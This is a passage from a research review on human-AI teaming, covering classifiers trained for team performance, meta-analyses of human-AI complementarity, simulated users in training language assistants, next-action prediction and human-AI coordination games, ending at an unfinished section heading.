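Developers usually train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to be as accurate as possible by itself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed training it to maximise the team's score instead. In their model, the person either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and solves the case. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case costs λ points of effort. The person solves cases correctly with probability a and believes the AI's stated confidence, so they accept a recommendation when that confidence is at least

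a − λ/(1 + β).

For a person who never errs (a = 1), with a penalty of 0.5 for the effort of solving a case and 1 for a wrong decision, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the AI's accuracy makes no difference to the team, because the person solves the case anyway. So training can give up accuracy on doubtful cases to make the AI more accurate, or more often confident, on the cases the person will leave to it.

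Bansal and colleagues tried this on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Training usually raised the average score it was meant to maximise, which was calculated from the AI's stated probabilities. But the points the team would actually have earned fell on all four real datasets. On one set of credit records, the retrained classifier had low confidence on every case, so the person had to decide them all. The team would have earned 0.5 points per case, compared with 0.575 using the ordinary classifier.

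The two scores can diverge because training counted a correct recommendation made with 80% confidence as 0.6 points and a wrong one as −0.6, while the team would gain or lose a full point. An exhaustive search over simpler classifiers had the same mismatch, so better optimisation alone would not have fixed it. The study used simulated people instead of human participants, and assumed they were perfectly rational and equally accurate on every case. This leaves out the difference between easy and hard cases that made adviser B useful.

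### A trial with people

*Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) uses a reliance model closer to the two-adviser example. People follow their own judgement when their confidence C is above some threshold, and otherwise take the AI's advice. Since the threshold varies, each training case should be weighted in proportion to the probability that the person will take the AI's advice on it. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that probability is 1 − C. An image that people classify with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 50% confidence gets 0.5.

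The task was to sort pictures into five categories of everyday things, such as churches and golf balls, and five breeds of dog. To estimate confidence, the researchers had 206 people classify 500 pictures without help and measured how often people agreed on each picture. A network then learned to predict this agreement for the other pictures.

In the main experiment, 130 people classified pictures with advice from either a standard network or one trained with the confidence weights. The table shows the share of correct answers. The figures for people alone come from the earlier group, who saw different pictures.

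| Pictures | People alone | Standard adviser alone | Weighted adviser alone | People with standard adviser | People with weighted adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted adviser was less accurate on its own, yet people did significantly better with it (p < .001). Its advice about objects was poor, but people seem to have mostly ignored it, and its advice about dogs, where they needed help, was good. This is the same pattern as with adviser B, but with real people making the decisions. It is good evidence that a model of human behaviour can improve a team, even one as simple as a single number for each picture.

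People did not follow the assumed rule exactly. On dogs, they scored 7 points below the weighted adviser, so they must have rejected some correct advice. The researchers stopped training both networks early, at about human accuracy, because fully trained networks would have been so accurate that people could add little. The result therefore applies to advisers that are roughly as good as their users.

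### An adviser that switches between agreeing and correcting

An adviser that is often wrong on easy cases may lose people's trust, and they may then ignore it on hard cases too. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, added this effect to the model. People still follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they do not, they take the advice with probability

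r = 1 − d,

where d is the share of confident cases in which the adviser disagrees with them. It makes no difference to r whether the adviser or the person was right.

This nearly removes adviser B's advantage. Suppose the person is confident on exactly the easy cases, every case has two possible answers, and the person and the adviser make errors independently. The person then disagrees with B on 30% of the easy cases and with A on 22%, so they take B's advice on 70% of the hard cases and A's on 78%. The team gets 85.2 cases right with B and 84.9 with A, compared with 90 and 88 in the simpler model.

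Amin and colleagues therefore trained two specialist networks. One learns to give the answer people would give when they are confident, and the other learns to be right when people are not. For each new case, the system shows the more confident specialist's advice. In the example, an ideal version would bring the team back to 90 by repeating the person's own answer on easy cases, which earns full trust, and giving B's advice on hard ones.

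The paper also proves a lower limit on what two specialists gain over the best single network:

gain ≥ ½ · κ · μ · p(1 − p) · D².

Here p is the share of cases in which people are confident, and κ is 2α − 1, where α is their accuracy in those cases. D measures how far apart the two specialists' settings are, and μ measures how quickly errors grow as a network moves away from its best settings. The gain is largest when confident and doubtful cases are equally common and call for very different networks. The limit applies to a weighted sum of the two training errors, so it does not directly guarantee that the team will make more correct decisions.

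The researchers tested the system on the pictures of objects and dogs, this time with simulated people. They based the simulated people's accuracy and confidence on the group of 206 and used the trust formula to determine when they took advice. Without advice, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

| Adviser | Adviser alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 69.9% | 69.1% |
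| Specialist in agreeing | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in correcting | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single network trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching adviser raised the simulated team's accuracy by 6 points over the standard network and by 4 over the single network trained for the team. But it was also nearly 13 points more accurate alone than the standard network. The researchers had again stopped training each network at about human accuracy, and combining two specialists allowed the adviser to exceed that limit. Some of the team's gain may therefore come from better advice. Testing a standard adviser with the same 82.6% accuracy as the switching adviser would separate the effect of better advice from the effect of trust. The switching adviser was also more accurate alone than when paired with the simulated people.

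The test also relies on the trust formula that the system was designed around. Earlier experiments suggest that people trust an AI less when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about, but the exact formula is an assumption. If people use advice differently, the benefit could shrink or disappear. In the example, the person gets 6 of the 60 easy cases wrong, and the ideal switching adviser would endorse all 6 mistakes. This does no harm in the model, where confident people ignore advice. But a real person who was thinking of checking their answer might be reassured and leave it wrong.

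People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy may predict their reliance on it better than their self-confidence does. In an experiment with 240 people, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that whether people accepted an AI's scripted outputs depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be, and less on how confident they were in themselves. Beliefs about accuracy also change with experience, so a reliance model fitted on the first day may be wrong a month later.

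### How often teams beat their better member

*Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 measurements of how well people did with AI. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable.

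On average, people with AI advice did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average hides large differences:

| Type of experiment | Team compared with its better member |
|---|---|
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
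| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, because only 34 measurements were of such tasks, but it was significantly different from the loss for choices.

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. It used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

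Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the results. The analysis shows how much room there is for improvement, but it did not compare advisers trained with a model of their users to advisers trained without one, so it gives little direct evidence on whether such models help.

AI has become far more capable since those experiments, which makes it harder for people to add anything. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine tests to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The topics included specialist knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions. A rule that chose between the AI's answer and people's answers based on their confidence was right on 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on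 only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence hardly helped identify those questions because it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues then tried live help on questions where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions that the AI had got right, so people had become better at accepting good advice. There was little sign that they could catch bad advice, since their 5.3-point improvement on questions the AI had got wrong was not significant.

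Another method split each question into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was lying.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people advised by an AI that was right 75% of the time had similar trouble. When they overrode its advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone who overrode advice at random would reject three correct recommendations for every wrong one. The experiment also tested different ways of presenting the advice. The results differed almost exactly as they would if some presentations simply made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

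### When a team can beat both members

A person who can only choose between their own answer and an AI's gains nothing when both are wrong. Suppose the person and the AI each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32 questions, and a person who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 96. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, they disagree on only about 6 questions, and the best possible score is 83.

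*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that when the correlation between two team members is above a certain level, no rule that combines their answers according to confidence can beat the better member. In the paper's model, higher correlation means that the members disagree mostly when both are unsure, so confidence no longer helps to choose between their answers. In picture classification, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with actual team accuracy. However, a rule produced the team answers by combining recorded human answers with an AI's, so nobody was responding to advice.

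The exact limit is less convincing than the general idea. The paper's simple formula holds only when both members are right about half the time. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a limit of 3.2 on a correlation that cannot exceed 1. The theory also leaves out discussion, in which a person and an AI might reach an answer that neither had at the start.

When people do take advice, they may also count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same shadow in a scan, their agreement adds little, but the doctor may treat it as independent confirmation. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when correlation neglect makes advice harmful.

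Their model treats evidence as a collection of clues. Let n_H be the number of clues the person has, n_A the number the AI has, and λ the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person adds the AI's evidence to their own with a weight β, which represents trust. If they ignore the overlap completely, advice makes them less accurate when

n_A/n_H < (β + 2λ − 2)/β.

For example, suppose a person has 20 equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time. The AI has 10 clues, 9 of which the person already has. If the person trusts the AI fully (β = 1), they count those 9 clues twice, and their accuracy falls to 79.2%. If they accounted for the overlap, the one new clue would raise their accuracy to 80.6%. With the same 90% overlap, the AI would need more than 16 clues before its advice helped a person who trusted it fully.

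The right-hand side is positive only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2, so advice can do this kind of harm only when the overlap is large or trust is high. Lower trust protects people who count evidence twice, but it also wastes good advice, so a strong AI outperforms the team sooner. A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse with advice than the person or the AI would alone.

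Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a set of records in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and answered again. The analysis covered 315 people who had worked with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% before the advice to 82.4% after it. With GPT-4o, people reached 85.1%, significantly less than the 88.4% it scored alone. With Llama, they scored 79.5%, about the same as the model's 78.7%.

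The estimated trust was 0.285, so people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At this level of trust, even someone who ignored overlap completely would be harmed only if the overlap exceeded 86%. So double-counting probably did these people very little harm, and their main mistake was to reject good advice.

The researchers also simulated how accurate people would be if they knew better when to trust the AI. Whenever a person and the AI had disagreed, a rule replaced the person's final answer with whichever of the two answers was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real people, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points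 less accurate than the real people, who had read the AI's response and could judge its reasoning. The rule did not take that reasoning into account.

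## Simulated users in the training of language assistants

People usually work with a language assistant over several messages. For example, someone might ask for a cover letter, read the draft, object to the tone, and only then mention that the job is abroad. Developers often train assistants on ratings of single replies, which favours replies that look good immediately. Training on how whole conversations turn out requires far more conversations than people can supply, so a second language model plays the user. This *simulated user* is a human model with the same role as the clone that partnered the AI in Overcooked.

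### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant in this way:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to play a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns.
3. A program scores the resulting conversation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to give replies that lead to high scores.

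The score of a conversation is

S + J − min(λN, 1).

S measures how well the result meets the user's goal, for instance whether the finished code works. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for length. The value of a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it.

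In one example, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but the function also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The user objects, and the corrected code is still wrong. The trained assistant first asks about these choices and then writes code that works. The hasty reply scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher when the evaluation extended two or three turns ahead.

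The table compares the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same model instructed to ask questions and with one of the four trained versions. GPT-4o-mini played the user in all these tests.

| Assistant | Similarity to target document (0–100) | Coding problems solved | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
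| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Task results improved modestly. Engagement ratings rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 for documents, and conversations became shorter in all three tasks. Because training and testing used the same simulator, some of this improvement could come from the assistant learning patterns specific to that simulator.

Wu and colleagues therefore also ran a trial in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. They gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to 56.9% of the documents written with CollabLLM, against 39.3% of those written with the original model. A version of the original model that was simply instructed to ask questions worked less well than CollabLLM, and people took longer with it. One participant complained that it "asked me the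 same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Practice with a simulated user can help real people. The trial used only one simulator, so it can't show whether the simulator had to be realistic.

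### Models trained to write as users do

A language model prompted to play a user still shows the habits it learned as a helpful assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, and trained the model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. This is behaviour cloning with messages as the actions. The model also learned to predict when users stop writing.

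The table compares it with GPT-4o playing a user.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap in wording with the summary of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant is unsure | 39% | 94% | – |
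| Keeps to the request when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | – |

The last two rows measure persistence. When the assistant said it didn't know the answer to a quiz question, GPT-4o often stopped playing the user and answered the question itself. It also let the assistant change the subject more easily. GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on both measures, so a more capable assistant was not necessarily a better simulated user.

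As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. That is plausible, but no human users attempted these tasks, and a simulator can make a task harder in ways that people would not. UserLM-8b added requirements that were not part of the task, such as a name for the function, far more often than GPT-4o did.

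In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their 100-point index of resemblance to people, below GPT-4o at 71.2 and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, at 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did. These problems probably reflect distribution shift, since UserLM-8b was trained on open-ended chats and here had to follow a detailed script.

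The assistants playing customers had different faults. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. It expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. It also changed its approach more than twice as often as people, who might instead complain and insist. When Zhou and colleagues described such differences in the instructions to another model, GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

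### Whether simulated and real users give the same results

An agent's success rate with simulated users often differs from its success rate with people. The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent scored between 0.644 and 0.796 depending only on which model played the user. The simulated users' most common fault was giving away information too early, but the agent's pass rate was only 4 percentage points lower in conversations where this happened, so a developer who looked only at the agent's score would probably miss it.

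Seshadri and colleagues found large errors in both directions. On tasks where an agent had failed in all five attempts with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three attempts out of five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Luck may explain part of the first gap, since five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible, but it is a poor explanation for the second.

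The simulation was also more accurate for some people than for others. Agents succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. A developer relying on simulated users could therefore overlook the people the agent serves worst.

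Simulated users are more reliable for ranking assistants. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people did. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle emotional conversations, rankings from two simulators correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. But each simulator scored its own model higher than the other simulator did, so the researchers excluded those scores. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 45 people's ranking of three assistants for a cooking task agreed with the assistants' simulated scores, although the simulated users talked to the assistants much more often than people did.

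With three or four assistants, though, there are few possible rankings, so a match is more likely to occur by chance. Agreement on averages can also hide disagreement about individuals. GPT-4o picked the favourite model of the person it was simulating only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the model listed first in their instructions as the best in 45% of trials, and the model listed last as the best in 7%. People showed only a slight preference for one position.

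Simulations match human results more closely when the simulator has more information about each person. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. They gave GPT-4o a profile of each user, covering things like message length, knowledge of the subject and how the person gives feedback. The correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. A simulated tutoring session cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one. However, Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce. A developer testing a new assistant would have profiles only of people who had used other assistants, and those people may behave differently with the new one.

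The usual checks miss some faults in simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four sets of simulator tests all failed to detect the alteration.

### Does a more faithful simulator produce a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and scoring, and varied only the simulated user. All the main simulators started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three versions were instructed to play a user, and one was trained further on real users' messages, as UserLM-8b was.

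The researchers compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, and used language models to judge the replies. They also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original, where 50% means no difference.

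| Simulated user in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, with real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
| Role-play, with varied personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with people, training against plain role-play made no detectable difference, but training against the more faithful simulator did (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). In direct comparisons, people chose the assistant trained with the faithful simulator over the one trained with plain role-play 57.3% of the time. This experiment is close to the clean test that the Overcooked experiments lacked, and its results support the claim that a better human model makes a better partner.

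Larger versions of the simulator trained on real messages predicted those messages better, and on WildBench the assistant's win rate against the original rose from 67.9% with the smallest simulator to 75.0% with the largest. Larger and more capable role-players brought no significant improvement, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

Variety might explain why the faithful simulator produced a better assistant, as it might explain the clone's success in Overcooked. Role-players tend to write predictable messages, whereas a model trained on real messages writes more varied ones. Suh and colleagues suggest that the faithful simulator exposed the assistant to a wider range of behaviour. In their tests with simulated users, the assistant trained with this simulator scored highest with every simulator, including ones it had not been trained with, while assistants trained with role-players did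 noticeably worse with simulators trained on real messages. Adding personalities to the role-player made its messages more varied and closed part of the gap on WildBench.

The trial with people also left out the better role-players, so only WildBench shows an advantage over them. WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as the faithful simulator's training data, which may have favoured the assistant trained with that simulator. People in the trial judged individual replies, so it doesn't show whether they ended up with better writing or finished sooner. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, and each simulator was used to train just one assistant at that size, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

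CollabLLM had also trained with a role-player, and people did prefer it to the original model. The two projects differed in the assistant, the simulator and the scoring. For example, CollabLLM's score included progress towards a known target document, and its simulator was instructed to imitate the style of earlier user messages. Role-play may be good enough when the rest of the training gives the assistant a clear goal.

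### Predicting what people do on their computers

A user's messages to an assistant reveal only part of what they are doing. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) describes a system that observes someone's activity and records what it infers. For instance, it might infer from a friend's message that the user is preparing for a wedding. An assistant then uses these notes to find and carry out useful tasks without being asked.

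In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts a user's next actions. They collected screenshots from a month of phone use by 20 people, 1,800 hours in all, and used a model that reads images to turn them into descriptions of over 360,000 actions. Their predictor, LongNAP, reasons about what the user is doing, searches its notes from earlier in the month, and predicts what the user will do next. A language model rates how similar the prediction is to what the user then does, from 0 to 1, and this rating is the reward in training.

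LongNAP averaged 0.38 when trained separately on each person, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples of the person's past actions. It scored at least 0.5 on 17.1% of its forecasts, which roughly means that it got the main actions right even if some details were wrong. That share rose to 26% among the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Some people were much easier to predict than others. One user did almost nothing on the phone except fill in surveys, and even the simpler methods predicted that person fairly well.

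Whether such accuracy is useful depends on what the assistant does with the forecast. Suppose a correct action saves the user 10 seconds and undoing a wrong one takes 5. Acting without asking then saves time on average only if the forecast is right more than a third of the time, and even LongNAP's confident forecasts are right less often than that. If the assistant only makes a suggestion, and a wrong one takes 1 second to dismiss, the forecast needs to be right just over 9% of the time.

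A correct forecast can also be useless. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a user who has snoozed the alarm three times and will probably do so again. An assistant that snoozed it for them would be no help. The researchers have released a demonstration assistant that carries out the predicted actions, but a prediction's similarity to what the user did next doesn't measure whether such an assistant saves time. Finding that out requires counting the suggestions people accept and measuring the time saved.

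### Sharing an understanding of the task

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, argue that a good partner, which they call a *thought partner*, should understand the person's goals, beliefs and limits. But the person should also be able to understand it, and both should share an accurate picture of the world or the task.

Programming is one of their examples. In 2024, the coding tool GitHub Copilot specialised in suggesting the next piece of code. A human colleague would also work out what the program is for, notice what the other person doesn't know, and explain why the code fails, all of which take more than predicting the next line well.

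Even with a perfect model of its user, an assistant still needs to understand the task. A tutor might know exactly which step a student will get wrong, but can't correct it without knowing the maths. This requirement is easy to overlook in Overcooked, because the AI can learn the rules of the kitchen by practising in it. A writing assistant has no such simulator of good writing, so its training depends on a score that may be wrong. Scores can be wrong even in customer service, where a program can check the final records. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures to be successful.

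The results of Suh and colleagues fit this view. On WildBench, practice with the faithful simulator made the assistant's replies clearer and more specific, but did not significantly change the accuracy of its numbers or code. Its advantage over the assistant trained with plain role-play was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding.

Collins and colleagues go further and argue that imitating people on a large scale is a fragile way to get such a partner. They would build in explicit models of what the person believes and wants, and of how limited time and memory affect the person's choices. The shared-control robots that inferred a person's goal from joystick movements are a simple example of this approach. The simulator trained on real messages still produced an assistant that people preferred without such explicit models, so imitation can help at least somewhat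 in making a good partner. Suh and colleagues did not test a simulator with explicit beliefs and goals, which might have done better or worse.

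## When people and AI adapt to each other

The human models that train AI partners in Overcooked and Hanabi respond to the current situation, such as where the partner is standing or which hint it has just given. But most of them respond the same way whoever the partner is and however many games the two have played, whereas people adapt to their partner. Someone who has twice bumped into an AI that never gives way, for example, will probably start stepping aside early. Records of people playing with one another contain few examples of this, because most people give way sometimes. An AI that trained with a model imitating those records may therefore plan for behaviour that people have since changed in response to the AI's habits.

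### Collecting new data with the current AI

Let hₐ be the way people behave once they are used to an AI that plays policy a. A clone provides a single fixed h, and the best response to it is the a that maximises V(a, h). But the designer wants the a that maximises

V(a, hₐ),

where the person's behaviour changes along with the AI's.

One remedy is to have people play with the current AI, retrain the human model on those games, and use the retrained model to train a new AI. Developers can repeat this until neither the model nor the AI changes. The human model then covers the situations that the AI creates, but the stable outcome may still be a poor one.

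Suppose a person and an AI each go left or right in every round. They earn 5 points if both go left, 8 if both go right, and nothing otherwise. People start by going left, so the AI learns to go left too. Records of their games then show people still going left, so retraining the AI on them changes nothing. Now suppose people would switch to going right after three rounds with an AI that kept going right. That AI would earn nothing in those three rounds, but from the ninth round on, its total would be higher than if it had gone left.

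Swamy and colleagues' simulated car got stuck in this way because it never tried merging ahead of the other driver. The new records therefore need some games in which the AI does things it would not normally do, which may annoy people or, on a real road, endanger them. Each cycle also needs new games played by people, whereas the Overcooked and Hanabi studies described so far mostly relied on records collected once.

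### What the person thinks the AI is doing

Another option is to model why people change. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) assumed that people watch the AI, guess its goal and act on the guess. In their game, a person and an AI move around a grid and can't talk to each other. Each has their own star and triangle, and they score only if both reach the same shape.

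The researchers first told 190 people which goal to reach and trained a model, or clone, to imitate them. The clone matched 79% of the actions of people who were not in its training data, while a model based on taking the shortest path matched 45%. Clones trained on games with one AI partner predicted people's actions in games with other AI partners about equally well, so the human model carried over in this case. But people who already knew their goal had little reason to react to the AI, except to avoid collisions.

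The model of beliefs assumes that people expect the AI to move as another person would. It uses the same calculation that the shared-control robots used to infer a person's goal, but here the AI predicts what the person will infer about the AI's goal. The clone supplies the probability of each move. Suppose the person thinks the AI is equally likely to be heading for the star or the triangle, and the AI steps up. If 60% of people heading for the star would step up there, but only 20% of those heading for the triangle, the person should now be 75% sure that the AI is heading for the star. A second step with the same probabilities would raise this to 90%.

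The belief model predicted individual guesses poorly. In a simpler game with two possible goals, people guessed the right one 59% of the time, and the model matched their guesses 58% of the time. Its cross-entropy was 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always giving each goal a 50% chance (assuming natural logarithms), so the model was too confident.

The belief model was still useful for making an AI's goals easier for people to recognise. Yu and colleagues trained an AI with extra reward for moves that would lead the belief model to infer its true goal. They then showed 300 people short sequences of moves by different AIs. People identified the goals of ordinary AIs only 55–60% of the time, and did significantly better with the AI trained with the extra reward.

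The researchers also trained an AI to collaborate with a simulated person who infers its goal. The table shows how this AI and three others scored with two kinds of simulated partner.

| Simulated partner | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Trained with clone | Trained with belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Clone that infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

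Training with the belief model helps only if the partner pays attention to the AI and hurts otherwise, so it was unclear whether it would help with real people. In the final experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs. The AI trained with the belief model scored significantly higher than all the others (p < .0001 against the clone-trained AI). The clone-trained AI scored higher than self-play, but its score was not significantly different from that of Fictitious Co-Play, which used no human records.

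One layout shows how the belief-trained AI may have gained its advantage. That AI began by moving up, towards the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play AI moved down, which revealed little about its goal, and only 5 of 13 people went to the matching shape. A simpler AI that committed to one goal early might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) modelled how people learn from experience, with less success. In the task, a medic and a firefighter repeatedly choose which of two rooms to search for victims. Sometimes they should search the same room and sometimes different ones. The human model estimates the value of each room by averaging past outcomes, giving more weight to recent and similar cases. One AI chose as this model would. Another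 used the model to predict its partner's choice, then picked the best room given that prediction.

In simulations, teams did best when exactly one member predicted the other's behaviour. Two predicting agents did badly when they needed to split up, because each assumed that its partner was not predicting. With 194 real people, however, the predicting AI earned 64% of the available payoff on average and the non-predicting AI earned 65%. An optimal partner earned 86% and a random one 54%.

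The likely reason is that the model never matched more than about 65% of people's choices, while guessing between two rooms would match half. Fitting the model to each person raised this to 80%. When Seow and colleagues replayed the recorded choices with fitted models, the predicting AI regained some of its advantage. But they had fitted the models to those same choices, and recorded choices can't react to a new partner. The experiment also hid the AI's choices from people, so it tested whether an AI can follow a learning person, not whether the two can adapt to each other.

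### Showing people the AI's next moves

One can help the person predict the AI instead of having the AI predict the person. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left an Overcooked agent unchanged, trained a separate program to forecast its next three moves, and showed the forecasts on screen as arrows and icons. The program learned from the agent's games with copies of itself and with other agents, so it needed no records of human play.

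In the trial, 87 people played in five kitchens with a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. One group saw the forecasts, one saw random arrows and one saw neither. The real forecasts significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens, with both agents. Random arrows did not help, so the benefit came from the forecasts' content.

The exception was a large kitchen with an obvious division of labour, where one cook fills the pots and the other serves. The cooks rarely cross paths there, so a forecast is little help. Everyone also played in that kitchen last, so practice may have made the forecasts less necessary.

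People who saw the forecasts felt better able to predict their partner but were no more satisfied with it. The forecasts were right for 60–87% of moves. In eight of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, they were less accurate with people than with software partners, probably because people led the agent into unfamiliar situations. Distribution shift therefore affects models of the AI as well as models of people.

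This supports part of the rival view, since better mutual understanding raised the score without any model of the human. But Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with the forecasts to mislead people.

### Recognising a partner's style during play

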